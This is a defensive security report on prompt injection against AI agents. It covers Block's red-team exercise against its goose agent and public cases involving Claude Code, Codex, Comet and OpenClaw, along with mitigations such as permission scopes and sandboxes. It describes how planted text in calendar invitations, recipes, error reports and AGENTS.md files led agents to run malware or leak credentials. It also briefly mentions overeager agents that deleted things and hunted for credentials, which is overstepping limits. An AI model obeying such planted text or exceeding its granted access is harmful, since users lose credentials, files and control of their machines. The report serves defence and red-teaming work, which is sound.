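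One example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email gave a plausible business reason for its request, described the request as part of a familiar office procedure, and claimed that the assistant already had the necessary authority. Each of these claims addresses a doubt that a cautious assistant might have about whether the action is part of its job.

The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails about a hiring process and check every source that might have relevant information. Such a broad request makes injection easier because it is hard for the assistant to rule out any related step as outside the task. With a narrower request, the instructions in the same email would have been harder to pass off as part of the task.

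OpenAI gives this one example and cites its general experience, but does not count how many attacks use persuasion. Some further support comes from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by letting it practise against other models. OpenAI describes it as especially good at finding injections that use "human-like strategies".

Attacks that work by persuasion are harder to filter. A filter can look for text that tells a model to ignore its instructions, but a false claim that a procedure is approved looks just like a true one, and the filter often lacks the context to check it. OpenAI compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie.

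### A worker with capped powers

OpenAI's alternative starts from how companies protect their customer-service staff. Suppose a worker is allowed to give refunds and gift cards when a delivery arrives late or damaged. Her employer wants her to be generous with genuine complaints, but some customers will lie about a missing refund, and others will threaten her. Training helps her recognise these customers. The company still expects someone to fool her eventually, so the payment software limits how much she can refund to one customer, and other systems flag suspicious emails.

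The limit works even if no one knows whether the customer is lying. It also lets the worker stay helpful, because it caps what a mistake can cost the company. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls would apply to a human worker in the agent's position, and build those.

The comparison fits a coding agent less well. A company can cap refunds at a set amount, but a single command can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a server, and no one number measures the harm. The developer in the repository session would instead have to limit the kinds of action the agent can take, for example by letting it change files in the project but not publish code.

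### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security, to decide which actions need limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attack needs both, so a defender can stop it by removing either one or by guarding the connection between them.

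In the repository session, the README is a source because a stranger wrote it, and network access is a sink. The developer could remove the sink by blocking the network, or the source by letting the agent read only files she wrote, but the agent needs both to install the packages the README lists.

OpenAI says most attacks it sees are attempts to make ChatGPT pass private information from a conversation to an outsider, and that training usually leads the model to refuse. For the remaining cases, Safe Url is designed to detect when the model is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the model to find another way.

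This check suits an assistant whose main sink is a web address. A coding agent has many more sinks because the shell can start almost any program, and it encounters new sources whenever it opens a file or reads an error message. Listing them still helps the developer find sinks the task doesn't need.

The overeager agents in Anthropic's log deleted things and searched for credentials without any outsider's influence, so vetting what they read would not have stopped them. Removing an agent's ability to take a harmful action protects against both overeagerness and planted instructions. If an agent can't delete branches on the shared server, neither a planted line nor a vague request can lead it to delete them.

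### Whether injection resembles a scam

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and social engineering misleading. It responds to an earlier OpenAI statement about its Atlas browser, which likened injection to scams, another problem nobody has fully solved. The article argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably separate a user's instructions from an attacker's. Companies can train people to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. The article concludes that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

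The Decoder is right about the cause. A customer-service worker knows that a customer's letter is not an order from her manager, however official it looks, while a model has only a trained tendency to tell the two apart. Unlike scams on people, some injections have also worked without any persuasion, including the blunt early ones.

The contrast between people, who can be trained, and models, which remain unfixed, is weaker because training has made models much harder to hijack. On OpenAI's tests with injections in search results and tool outputs, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Against the stronger GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the share of indirect injections a model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder cites Claude Opus 4.5, which fell for targeted attacks more than 30% of the time, but Anthropic has since replaced that model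 several times.

Those gains still leave a problem that the comparison with a human worker hides. An attacker can repeat an attempt cheaply, against many copies of the same model. If attempts succeeded independently at the measured rates, an attacker would need about 18 of them for an even chance of one success at the older rate, and about 330 at Astra's:

$$1 - 0.9623^{18} \approx 0.50 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.9979^{330} \approx 0.50$$

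Real attempts aren't independent, since an injection that works once will probably work again on the same model, and one that fails may keep failing. But someone who can send email automatically can easily send 330 messages. A scammer who phoned 330 employees of one company would probably be noticed before succeeding.

OpenAI's March post places most of the responsibility on system designers. It asks developers to limit what a deceived agent can do, rather than asking users to get better at spotting deception, though Safe Url sometimes prompts users to approve a transmission. The refund cap protects the company equally well whether the worker was fooled because they were tired or kind, or was a language model that mistook a customer's letter for an order.

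## Block's red-team exercise against its own agent

Block, the financial company behind Square and Cash App, built an AI agent called goose for its engineers and non-technical staff. In an exercise named Operation Pale Fire, its red team (employees who play the attacker to test its defences) tried to get into colleagues' laptops through goose. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes two campaigns that failed and a third that succeeded. The failures are informative because most published demonstrations show only the attempt that worked.

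Block's account is undated, but The Register's *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer* (2026) had covered it by 14 January 2026. The exercise most likely took place between February and August 2025, against models much easier to hijack than current ones. ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, an automated summary of a talk by the team, dates it to autumn 2024, but also mentions employees using Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Goose's developers were still adding protections against this kind of attack in August 2025.

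### What goose could reach

goose is an open-source harness that works with models from many companies. It comes with a shell tool, so it can run commands with the employee's own permissions. Extensions connect it to other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Block's staff could add extensions for their calendars, shared documents and project tickets.

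The red team wanted to know how an attacker with no prior access to Block could use goose to gain a first foothold, by running their own program on an employee's laptop. Goose's shell tool could run the program, which made it a sink in the terms of OpenAI's source-sink analysis, so the team searched the popular extensions for a source. It chose Google Calendar because people outside Block could put invitations on an employee's work calendar, and goose read the descriptions whenever the employee asked about their day.

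Under the default settings, the agent could read an invitation and then run a command without asking the user for approval. Block's *Goose Permission Modes*, as of August 2025, lists four modes, ranging from one that only chats to "Completely Autonomous", the default, which changes and deletes files without approval. Block doesn't say which mode its employees were using during the exercise.

To choose the program goose would download, the red team asked Block's threat intelligence staff what malware criminals were using at the time. The team then built an imitation of a common infostealer, malware that collects passwords and other private data. This also let the team test whether the company's monitoring would detect it.

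### Calendar invitations

In the first campaign, the team sent employees calendar invitations from outside the company, with a suggestion to ask goose what was on their calendar. If an employee did, goose would fetch the day's events, including a planted instruction that gave it a routine-sounding reason to use the shell. The shell would then fetch the simulated malware from the team's server.

Google's limits on outside senders stopped the team at about 50 invitations a day. After some five days, no laptop had contacted the server.

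Block gives several reasons why the injections were unreliable. Employees could choose among many models, and an injection tuned to one often failed on another, even from the same company. A model might also ignore the injected instruction on one run and follow it on the next. The rest of the conversation also varied with which extensions an employee had turned on and how full their calendar was. The calendar extension was completely updated during the campaign, and afterwards it often requested the wrong dates and never fetched the planted event.

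ZenML adds that the team had tuned its injection to Claude Sonnet 3.5, and that the injection mostly failed on Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4. The team had also tested on calendars with two or three events, while a real employee had eight to ten, so the planted text made up a smaller part of what the model read. ZenML's account of the update differs from Block's. It says the new version returned so much text that it crowded the model's context, the limited text a model can take in at once, though both problems could have occurred. The team concluded that it should have built an automated test across models, versions and realistic calendars before sending anything.

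None of these obstacles was a security control. The extension's date error protected employees only until someone fixed it, and an employee could lose the protection of a resistant model by picking another from the menu. The team's server recorded only the last step of the chain, so if it recorded nothing, that could mean the model had resisted, the extension had missed the event, or the employee had never asked goose about her calendar.

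Five days of silence is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose each of about 250 invitations had an independent 0.5% chance of success. The team would still have seen no successes more than a quarter of the time:

$$(1 - 0.005)^{250} \approx 0.29$$

At that rate, 50 invitations a day would compromise a laptop about every four days on average. In practice, one faulty extension can block all the invitations, but an attacker can wait until it is fixed.

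A confirmation step before shell commands would have given the employee a chance to stop this attack. She had asked about her meetings, so a request to run a command would have looked out of place. goose's *Managing Tool Permissions* lists system commands among the actions suited to its "Ask Before" setting, which is available only in the two approval modes, not in the default autonomous mode. The "Never Allow" setting would have blocked the command even if she wasn't paying attention, and someone who uses goose only to plan her day would lose nothing by denying it shell access.

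### A shared workflow in a staged meeting

The team then turned to goose's "recipes", reusable workflows that bundle instructions, extensions and settings so that employees can share a working setup. goose added a recipe's text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. Models usually give these instructions more weight than a calendar entry, so the team could expect more consistent results across models and versions of goose. A user could load a recipe just by opening a link, and goose showed little of what the recipe contained.

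According to ZenML, the team first showed the idea worked with a recipe that opened a browser and played Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". The version for employees included a planted instruction to fetch the simulated malware.

The calendar invitations now linked to the recipe and to a video meeting. ZenML reports that employees showed up to one of these meetings, which caught the team unprepared. The team prepared slides for the next one, ran it like an internal training session, and ended with a demonstration in which the attendees ran the recipe themselves.

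The team's server received several requests, but the malware never ran because a typo in the planted instruction stopped goose from downloading and starting it. ZenML adds that goose had corrected the typo by itself during testing, so the team did not notice it, but goose failed to correct it reliably when employees were tricked into running the recipe. The team fixed the typo and kept sending invitations, but the daily limit slowed progress.

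A confirmation step would have been less effective here than in the calendar campaign. The attendees believed a colleague was teaching them a new feature, and a presenter who could get them to run something could also tell them to approve the prompt. Blocking shell access outright would have stopped the download whatever the presenter said. Employees would also have needed to see the recipe's full instructions before running it, including any text the screen didn't normally show.

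### A bug report to goose's developers

The team's last campaign ran alongside the daily invitations. The team contacted goose's developers through public channels, posing as a user who had found a display bug in recipes. One member knew the technical subject well enough to make the report convincing. A Block employee opened the attached recipe to investigate, goose followed the instruction planted in it, and the simulated infostealer started on the employee's laptop.

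The employee was doing the job properly, since developers investigate a bug by reproducing it, and reproducing a fault in a recipe means running the recipe. The bug report therefore gave the employee a legitimate reason to take the one action the attacker needed. The attack used the same authority as the earlier campaigns, a shell running under an employee's account, but this employee worked on goose itself.

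A confirmation step was more likely to stop this chain than either of the other two. A developer investigating a display fault has little reason to let goose download and run a program from an unknown server, and is more likely than most people to recognise a command that does this. Still, the developer might expect an unfamiliar recipe to run a few commands. Opening the recipe in a disposable environment without credentials would have limited the harm even if the developer suspected nothing.

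The red team had to deceive first a person and then a model. It used the bug report to get the developer to run the recipe, and the planted text to get goose to run the malware. Block lists social engineering among its lessons and wants security training to cover it. Deceiving the developer didn't require an agent, since a stranger could have sent an ordinary program disguised as a test case. But a recipe looks like a page of settings, and people who would hesitate to run a stranger's program may not expect a recipe to start one.

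Block reports one compromised laptop. It doesn't say how many people the team contacted in the last campaign, how many attended the staged meeting, or how many of the invited employees used the calendar extension. The exercise shows that an outsider could start with a public message and get malware onto a Block laptop, but it gives no success rate that another company could apply to itself.

### Detection and containment

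Shortly after the final campaign began, Block's monitoring picked up behaviour that its Detection and Response Team investigated. The responders isolated the affected environment, then worked with the red team to trace the sequence from the agent's prompt to the activity on the laptop. ZenML attributes the alert to the infostealer's suspicious behaviour. The existing defences could have detected that behaviour however the infostealer had arrived.

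By then the malware was already running. Block doesn't say how long the delay was or how much a real infostealer could have sent out in that time. The result also depends on how closely the fake infostealer resembled malware that defenders already knew. An agent that leaks a document through an approved extension may leave only routine records, as in Zenity's example. According to ZenML, the security team later audited Block's extensions and found one for Google Docs that could share files with people outside the company.

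Block concluded that it did not have enough visibility into how agents interact with the computers they run on. It improved its records of agent activity, linked them more closely to events on the laptop, and added AI-specific steps to its instructions for responders.

### What Block changed

Block made four main changes, which would have affected the campaigns differently.

| Change | Campaigns it would have hindered | What it leaves open |
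|---|---|---|
| Calendars hide invitations from unknown outside senders until the employee responds to them | Calendar invitations and the staged meeting | Attackers can reach employees by other routes, as the bug report did |
| goose shows a recipe's instructions before running it | The staged meeting and the bug report | The user has to read the instructions and spot the problem |
| goose removes invisible characters when it loads a recipe | The staged meeting and the bug report | A planted instruction can also sit in plain view |
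| goose checks tool calls for signs of prompt injection | Potentially all three | The check recognises known patterns and can miss new ones |

goose's public code records when some of this work happened. amed-xyz (2025), a contributor to the project, wrote an alert for suspicious characters in new recipes, and the project adopted it on 19 August 2025. If the scan fails, the user still sees the general warning about new recipes, but not the specific alert. That general warning displays the recipe's title, description and instructions. According to goose's documentation, it appears the first time a user runs a recipe and returns only if the recipe changes, which avoids repeated prompts but makes the first decision count for all later runs.

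Two days after the project adopted the alert, Koelemeijer (2025) proposed the first version of injection detection, which compares the agent's tool calls with dangerous patterns. As of May 2026, goose's *Prompt Injection Detection* listed commands that download and run remote scripts among these patterns. The red team's attacks relied on this type of action. When the check flags a call, goose pauses and prompts the user to allow it once or deny it. An allowed command runs with the user's full permissions. Users had to turn the feature on, and the documentation describes it as "a safeguard, not a guarantee".

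Neither Block nor the goose project has published a miss rate or a false alarm rate for the detector. ZenML reports that open-source detectors raised so many false alarms that Block's staff risked ignoring them, and that Block's own classifier, followed by a second check from a language model, did better. The speaker still described both misses and false alarms as a struggle.

Some later work addresses the agent's permissions more directly. ZenML mentions lists of permitted commands for employees who don't need the whole shell. In March 2026, goose's *adversary mode* (2026) added an optional automated reviewer that compares a proposed action with the user's original task, but allows the action if the reviewer fails. By July 2026, goose also listed a macOS sandbox for its desktop application that can restrict file access, network connections and processes.

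goose's *agentic guardrails and controls* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such limits by comparing an injected agent to a web attack called cross-site request forgery. In that attack, a stranger's page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, and the site accepts it because the login is genuine. The browser is a confused deputy. In goose's version, the harness corresponds to the browser and the model to the stranger's page, so the harness should treat the model's requests as untrusted. Block's own advice is similar: never rely on the AI for access control.

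Despite that advice, goose's documentation still listed Autonomous as the default mode for new users in April 2026. Someone who installed goose that month and kept the defaults would get the warning about a new recipe, but once they accepted it, goose would run shell commands without asking for confirmation. James Nettesheim, Block's security chief, told The Register that the broader trade-off was between using the technology too little and accepting its security downsides.

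## How other agents were led to run malware or open remote access

Block's red team had to persuade a colleague to open a recipe. In most other public cases, the user only asked the agent to do ordinary work, and an outsider had already placed text where the agent would read it, such as in a project's files, an error tracker or a calendar invitation.

Public reports cover both demonstrations and observed attacks. In a demonstration, researchers attack a system they set up themselves, which shows that the attack can work. Observed attacks were found on victims' machines or in software that victims could download, which shows that criminals thought them worth trying. In a few tests that fall between the two, researchers put test code in public places and waited for other people's agents to run it. Security companies wrote many of the reports, and several of these companies sell products meant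 to stop the attacks they describe.

### Repositories and documentation

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text planted in a GitHub issue (a ticket reporting a problem with a project) could lead the coding agent Devin to download and run malware that gave him remote access. Devin works on a rented cloud machine, so Rehberger gained control of that machine and any secrets stored on it, but not of the user's laptop.

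A newer demonstration closely resembles the repository session. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), who work with Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, 0DIN, asked Claude Code to get a freshly copied project running. The agent read the setup notes, installed the requirements, tried the program and got an error message that named the step it had missed. When it ran that step, the researchers gained a live shell on the machine under the developer's account, with access to every key stored in its environment. The developer's screen showed two lines of ordinary setup messages.

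The agent trusted the project's setup notes and error message, as the user wanted it to. The project's files contained no finished malware, because the setup script fetched the harmful part from an outside server while it ran. Hall and Engelbrecht rightly conclude that no human reviewer would have seen the malware, but a careful one could have noticed that the script ran whatever that server sent back.

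A person who followed the same notes by hand would also have given the attacker access to the machine. But the agent treated the error as routine and continued, which made it less likely that anyone would read the script first. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. They give no success rate, model version or permission settings, so the demonstration can't show how often the attack would work. A network rule that allowed connections only to the package registry would have blocked the shell's connection to the attacker.

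*NomShub Vulnerability Chain Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Coding Tools* (Underhill, April 2026) reported a similar outcome in an AI code editor. A developer only had to open a malicious repository to give an attacker shell access that lasted beyond the session.

Criminals appear to have used this route as well. According to FixVibeCode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It*, the security company Field Effect caught a case on 23 April. A developer had copied a legitimate-looking repository whose configuration prompted Claude Code, running in the Cursor editor, to download and run AMOS Stealer, an infostealer. Less than two minutes passed between the first malicious download and the theft of credentials, too little time for a person to read an alert and act on it. This account is second-hand, so its details deserve less weight than a report from Field Effect would.

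An attacker can sometimes reach an agent without writing anything it reads, by registering a name that existing documentation already points to. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a test by researchers at an Israeli startup. They scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and collected the documentation files that the sites publish for AI systems. On 120 sites, about 2% of the total, a file pointed to a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that only contacted their server, which received the first contact within an hour.

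Here the agents trusted companies' own documentation, which was written in good faith but was wrong. A filter that looks for planted instructions would find none. The companies can fix the problem by correcting the files or registering the names themselves.

### Error reports

Developers often ask an agent to fix whatever errors their error tracker has recorded. Sentry, a popular tracker, collects error reports from the websites and apps that use it. Reports from websites come from visitors' browsers, so each site includes a public key for sending them. Anyone can copy that key and send a false report.

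Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack it calls "agentjacking". Tenet sent fake errors that included what looked like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve them. When a developer asked an agent to investigate, the agent followed the advice and installed a package Tenet had chosen, which ran under the developer's account. A malicious package could have collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

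Tenet hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex with an 85% success rate in controlled tests, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attacks. The success rate is much higher than model developers report for planted instructions. One likely reason is that the developer using the agent had asked for a fix, and a false report offered one.

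The reach of the attack is harder to judge. Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations, but SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* explains that these were organisations whose public keys Tenet had found. An attack also requires a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and lets it install packages. Tenet counts more than 100 agents that acted on its false errors. SC Media reports these as assistants at more than 100 companies, including one in the Fortune 100, while CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New "Agentjacking" Attack* describes several Fortune 500 companies as compromised. The agents ran Tenet's test code, but the result is more worrying than a laboratory test because the agents belonged to other people.

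Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it, called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one particular string. Sentry's position is reasonable, since it can't demand a password from every visitor whose browser reports a crash, but the filter does little against an attacker who can reword the report. Tenet wants to stop the attack when the agent acts, and has released a tool to do that.

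A follow-up in August added a second model to the chain. SecurityWeek describes a false report that Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read and adopted as its own proposed fix. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. Because the advice came from a legitimate source, the coding agent had even less indication that a stranger had written it. The harness would have to track where the content originally came from, since labelling each message by its immediate sender would not help.

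### Instruction files

Instruction files make an attacker's work easier because agents are supposed to obey them. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports that the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine as it was about to install a package already known to be malicious, and that none of the package's code ran. Forever's staff traced the order to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like engineering notes.

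Forever couldn't find out how the file got there, a point David (2026) also stresses in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. It suspects a website, because browsers can let a page save a file to Downloads without a click. Its researchers built such a page and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, using the real malicious package against Codex inside an isolated virtual machine. The attack worked over 90% of the time on Codex and about half the time on Claude Code, according to rulestack (2026) in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. The tests show that a website can deliver the file, but not that the customer's file came from one. Forever's summary for security leaders blurs this distinction by describing a website dropping the file and then saying the company caught the attack on a real machine.

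In Forever's tests, the planted file got the agent to change its own settings. The agent could then run the attacker's code or give away the user's login token, using permissions it already had through the user's account.

The report is inconsistent about how many people are at risk. It states in one place that about half of Forever's customers run a coding agent inside their Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured have employees who run coding agents at all. The second group would normally be much larger than the first. Both figures count companies, so one employee who once started an agent in Downloads would be enough for a company to be included.

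Agent harnesses could require the user's approval before following a downloaded instruction file. Forever Security points out that operating systems already do this for downloaded programs, and goose now shows a warning before it runs a new recipe. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, but the companies could still add this check. Until then, David advises people never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

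NVIDIA tested how Codex handles a malicious AGENTS.md file in a scenario that began with a compromised dependency. The file contained instructions to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to a program and keep quiet about it. According to daily.dev's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised dependency.

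This is largely right for NVIDIA's scenario, because a malicious package that already runs code on the developer's machine can do plenty of damage without an agent's help. The reasoning doesn't apply to a file that a website drops into Downloads, where no attacker's code runs until the agent turns the text into a running program. NVIDIA's recommendations fit both cases better. They include fixing the exact versions of dependencies, protecting instruction files from unexpected changes and limiting which files the agent can reach.

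### Extensions and settings files

On 29 October 2026, people who installed Anthropic's Claude Code extension from the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, could get a malicious copy. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, Anthropic did not develop this copy. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026), which summarises a later version of the notice, reports that the copy was available for about eleven hours.

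The extension gathered details about the computer and its user, then tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also describes the remote connection as an attempt. According to the later notice, whether the backdoor worked depended on "highly unusual circumstances" in which someone had started Cursor with administrator privileges. If so, most of the people who installed the extension were protected from the backdoor by a long-standing form of least privilege, running the editor under an ordinary account. That would not have stopped the extension from gathering information.

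In its first notice, Cursor said that no more than 5,000 users were affected and promised to contact them. That figure is an upper limit on how many people had the extension, not a count of machines under an attacker's control.

The users in this case trusted a marketplace and a familiar name, and the extension ran as its own program. No model made a mistake. Neither a version of Claude that could resist every planted instruction nor a confirmation step for the agent's tool calls would have made a difference, because the malicious code didn't need the agent to call anything.

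Attackers have also targeted the settings files that editors and harnesses load from a project. Falcon Internet describes a campaign called Miasma, which spread through software packages and repositories in June 2026. On 5 June the attackers used a contributor's compromised account to change 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories, planting files that included settings for Claude Code. A developer who avoids unfamiliar projects would have had little reason to avoid these, because they belonged to Microsoft. The figure doesn't show how many developers opened an altered repository while the changes were in place.

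Google Cloud documents a simpler example, a malicious settings file packaged in a coding challenge. When the user opens the project folder, the editor reads the file, which leads to the download of an attacker's program. On 19 March, someone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security products, and those products missed it for several days. It was flagged by a separate tool that describes what a file would do. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a group of attackers it was already tracking. This is one of the better-supported observed cases, but the attack targets people who use AI editors more than the AI itself.

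### Build systems

Companies also run agents unattended. GitHub can start an agent automatically when someone proposes a change to a project or reports a problem. On a public project, that person may be a stranger. The agent runs on a temporary machine that often holds the company's secrets, such as the keys used to publish software or pay for AI services.

The security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, and named the method "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* covered the findings in April 2026. Each agent read text from a proposed change, a comment or an issue as part of its job, and instructions planted there could lead it to collect credentials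 and publish them through GitHub, where the attacker could read them. The Copilot attack worked only if someone at the organisation first assigned the issue to the agent, while the other two needed nobody's help.

The first agent reviewed other people's code for security problems, so it had to read text from people who might be hostile. It did this on a machine that held secrets, with tools that could run commands. A reviewer needs to read code and write comments but rarely needs a general-purpose shell, so the organisation could have removed the shell without losing the service.

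The companies' responses mostly left those powers in place:

| Company | Response | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one tool and updated its documentation | The agent still had more tools than a security review needs |
| Google | Added instructions to the system prompt | The agent had the same tools as before |
| GitHub | Called the problem a known limitation of the architecture | The combination of untrusted text, tools and secrets |

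Guan argues that Anthropic should have granted only the tools the review needs, instead of removing the one used in the demonstration. He expects the attack to still work with different wording, but he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. Google's change has the same weakness as the line Quarkslab added to its medical assistant's instructions.

The three companies paid Guan a total of $1,937 in bounties. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received the finding in October 2025, raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 of that total. None of the three had published an advisory or given the flaw a CVE, the public catalogue number that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Teams that relied on those notices could have unknowingly run an older version for months.

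### Desktop and browser agents

Some browser agents can open files on the user's computer and use saved logins. In March 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed a family of flaws it calls PleaseFix. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one of them in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity that has a built-in agent. When a user asked the agent to deal with a meeting invitation, instructions planted in the invitation led it to open private files on the user's computer and send their contents to an outside server, all in under a minute.

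As in the first campaign of Block's red-team exercise, Comet acted on a calendar entry that an outsider could write. But this attack relied on different authority. It needed no shell or malware, only Comet's ability to read a file and visit a web address. Comet displayed internal safety warnings during the attack, but they came too late to help because the check didn't finish before the data left.

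Zenity also showed that an attacker could steer Comet into the password manager 1Password and take over the user's account. According to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*, this worked only if the user had installed the 1Password extension and left it unlocked. 1Password published an advisory and added stricter options, but placed the root cause in Perplexity's browser. This is the usual position of a service accessed through a confused deputy, since the attack looked to 1Password like a logged-in user opening the vault.

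Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025, bypassed Perplexity's 23 January 2026 fix, and announced the flaws only after further patches in February. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" rather than a bug. But an agent doesn't need access to the user's private files to accept a meeting, and a browser maker can permanently block that access without solving prompt injection.

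Later demonstrations showed attackers keeping control of an agent, rather than stealing data once. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs around the clock and connects to messaging services. A malicious web page got OpenClaw to save the attacker's text in its standing instructions, after which it quietly waited for further orders from the attacker's server. The assistant could remain hijacked after the user closed the page, so removing the malicious text from its instructions would matter as much as blocking the page.

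Rehberger reached a similar result with NanoClaw, a smaller assistant of the same type, in Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*. An uploaded file led the agent to schedule a recurring task that kept it in contact with the attacker. He found the attack surprisingly easy, partly because NanoClaw didn't specify which model to use and the underlying software fell back on a very old one, which he thought was Claude Sonnet 3.5. A user could have read about the latest models' resistance to injection and still have been running a model from 2024 without knowing it.

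In its August research, Tenet found that an attacker could use Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to send data to a remote server. Anthropic fixed the flaw without issuing a CVE, according to SecurityWeek.

### Demonstrated and observed attacks

The table groups the main cases by type of evidence and separates attacks in which a model had to follow an outsider's text from attacks on the software around the model.

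| Evidence | Case | Did a model have to be misled? | Furthest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Devin, 2025 | Yes | Remote access to the agent's cloud machine |
| Laboratory | Claude Code and the setup notes, June 2026 | Yes | Remote access to a developer's machine |
| Laboratory | Comment and Control, April 2026 | Yes | Theft of credentials from build systems |
| Laboratory | PleaseFix, March 2026 | Yes | Theft of private files and takeover of a password vault |
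| Laboratory | OpenClaw and NanoClaw, 2026 | Yes | Lasting control of a personal assistant |
| Field test | Agentjacking, June 2026 | Yes | Test code ran at outside organisations |
| Field test | Unregistered names in documentation, September 2026 | Yes, by a mistake in genuine documentation | Test code contacted the researchers' server |
| Found in use | Instruction file in Downloads, October 2026 | Yes | The agent tried to install malware, and Forever blocked it |
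| Found in use | AMOS Stealer through Cursor, April | Yes | Theft of credentials, by a second-hand account |
| Found in use | Settings in Microsoft's repositories, June 2026 | Probably not, since the harness loads settings itself | Attackers altered 73 repositories |
| Found in use | Settings file in a coding challenge, March | No | A confirmed malicious file, linked to a known group |
| Found in use | False Claude Code extension, October 2026 | No | Up to 5,000 users affected, with an attempted backdoor |

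All the laboratory cases involve a misled model, but only two of the five observed cases clearly do. The other three resemble older attacks on software suppliers, adapted to the files and extensions that AI developers now use. Criminals may prefer these attacks because a malicious extension runs every time, while Block's red team found that a planted instruction works only some of the time.

These cases are known only because somebody noticed them. Forever's software recognised a package that was already listed as malware, and VirusTotal received a copy of the settings file. Leaks through approved services leave fewer traces, so they are probably under-represented. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents are hijacked in ordinary work.

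Comet and Claude Code Security Review could have done their jobs without the access that the researchers exploited, so there is a case for withholding it. An agent that sets up an unfamiliar project is harder to restrict, because the developer wants it to run strangers' code. The better option there is to run the agent somewhere that holds no credentials.

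## Setting permission scopes

A developer who wants to limit an agent must decide what it can touch and when it must ask, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. A sandbox usually limits what the agent can touch, because the operating system enforces the sandbox even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Permission rules in the harness mostly determine when the agent must ask.

### What a scope can limit

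Current products let users limit reading, writing, running commands, network access, credentials, and how long a permission lasts.

Read and write rules specify which files or folders an agent can access. A Codex user who needs the agent to change files outside the project folder can add a second folder as a "writable root", which OpenAI describes as a way to extend the boundary without removing the sandbox. Claude Code has rules that allow or block particular paths. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, these rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and the common shell commands it recognises, but not a script that opens a file by itself, so blocking the script's access requires a sandbox.

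Rules for running commands match the command's text. For example, a rule might allow every command that begins with `git log`, which displays a project's history. Claude Code and Codex both split a simple chain of commands and check each one, so a forbidden command can't run just because it is chained to a permitted one. But an agent can often start a blocked program in a different way, and Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Blocking a whole tool is more dependable because Claude Code then removes the tool from the model's input.

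Network rules list the domains an agent may contact. OpenAI advises users to name specific domains and to treat a rule matching every domain as broad access. In Claude Code, a rule for the agent's web-reading tool doesn't restrict the shell. The shell can make its own connections, so the sandbox needs a network limit too.

Credentials can have scopes too. OWASP recommends giving an agent temporary credentials made for the current task instead of the developer's long-lived ones. An attacker who steals a key that expires within an hour and can only read one repository can do little with it.

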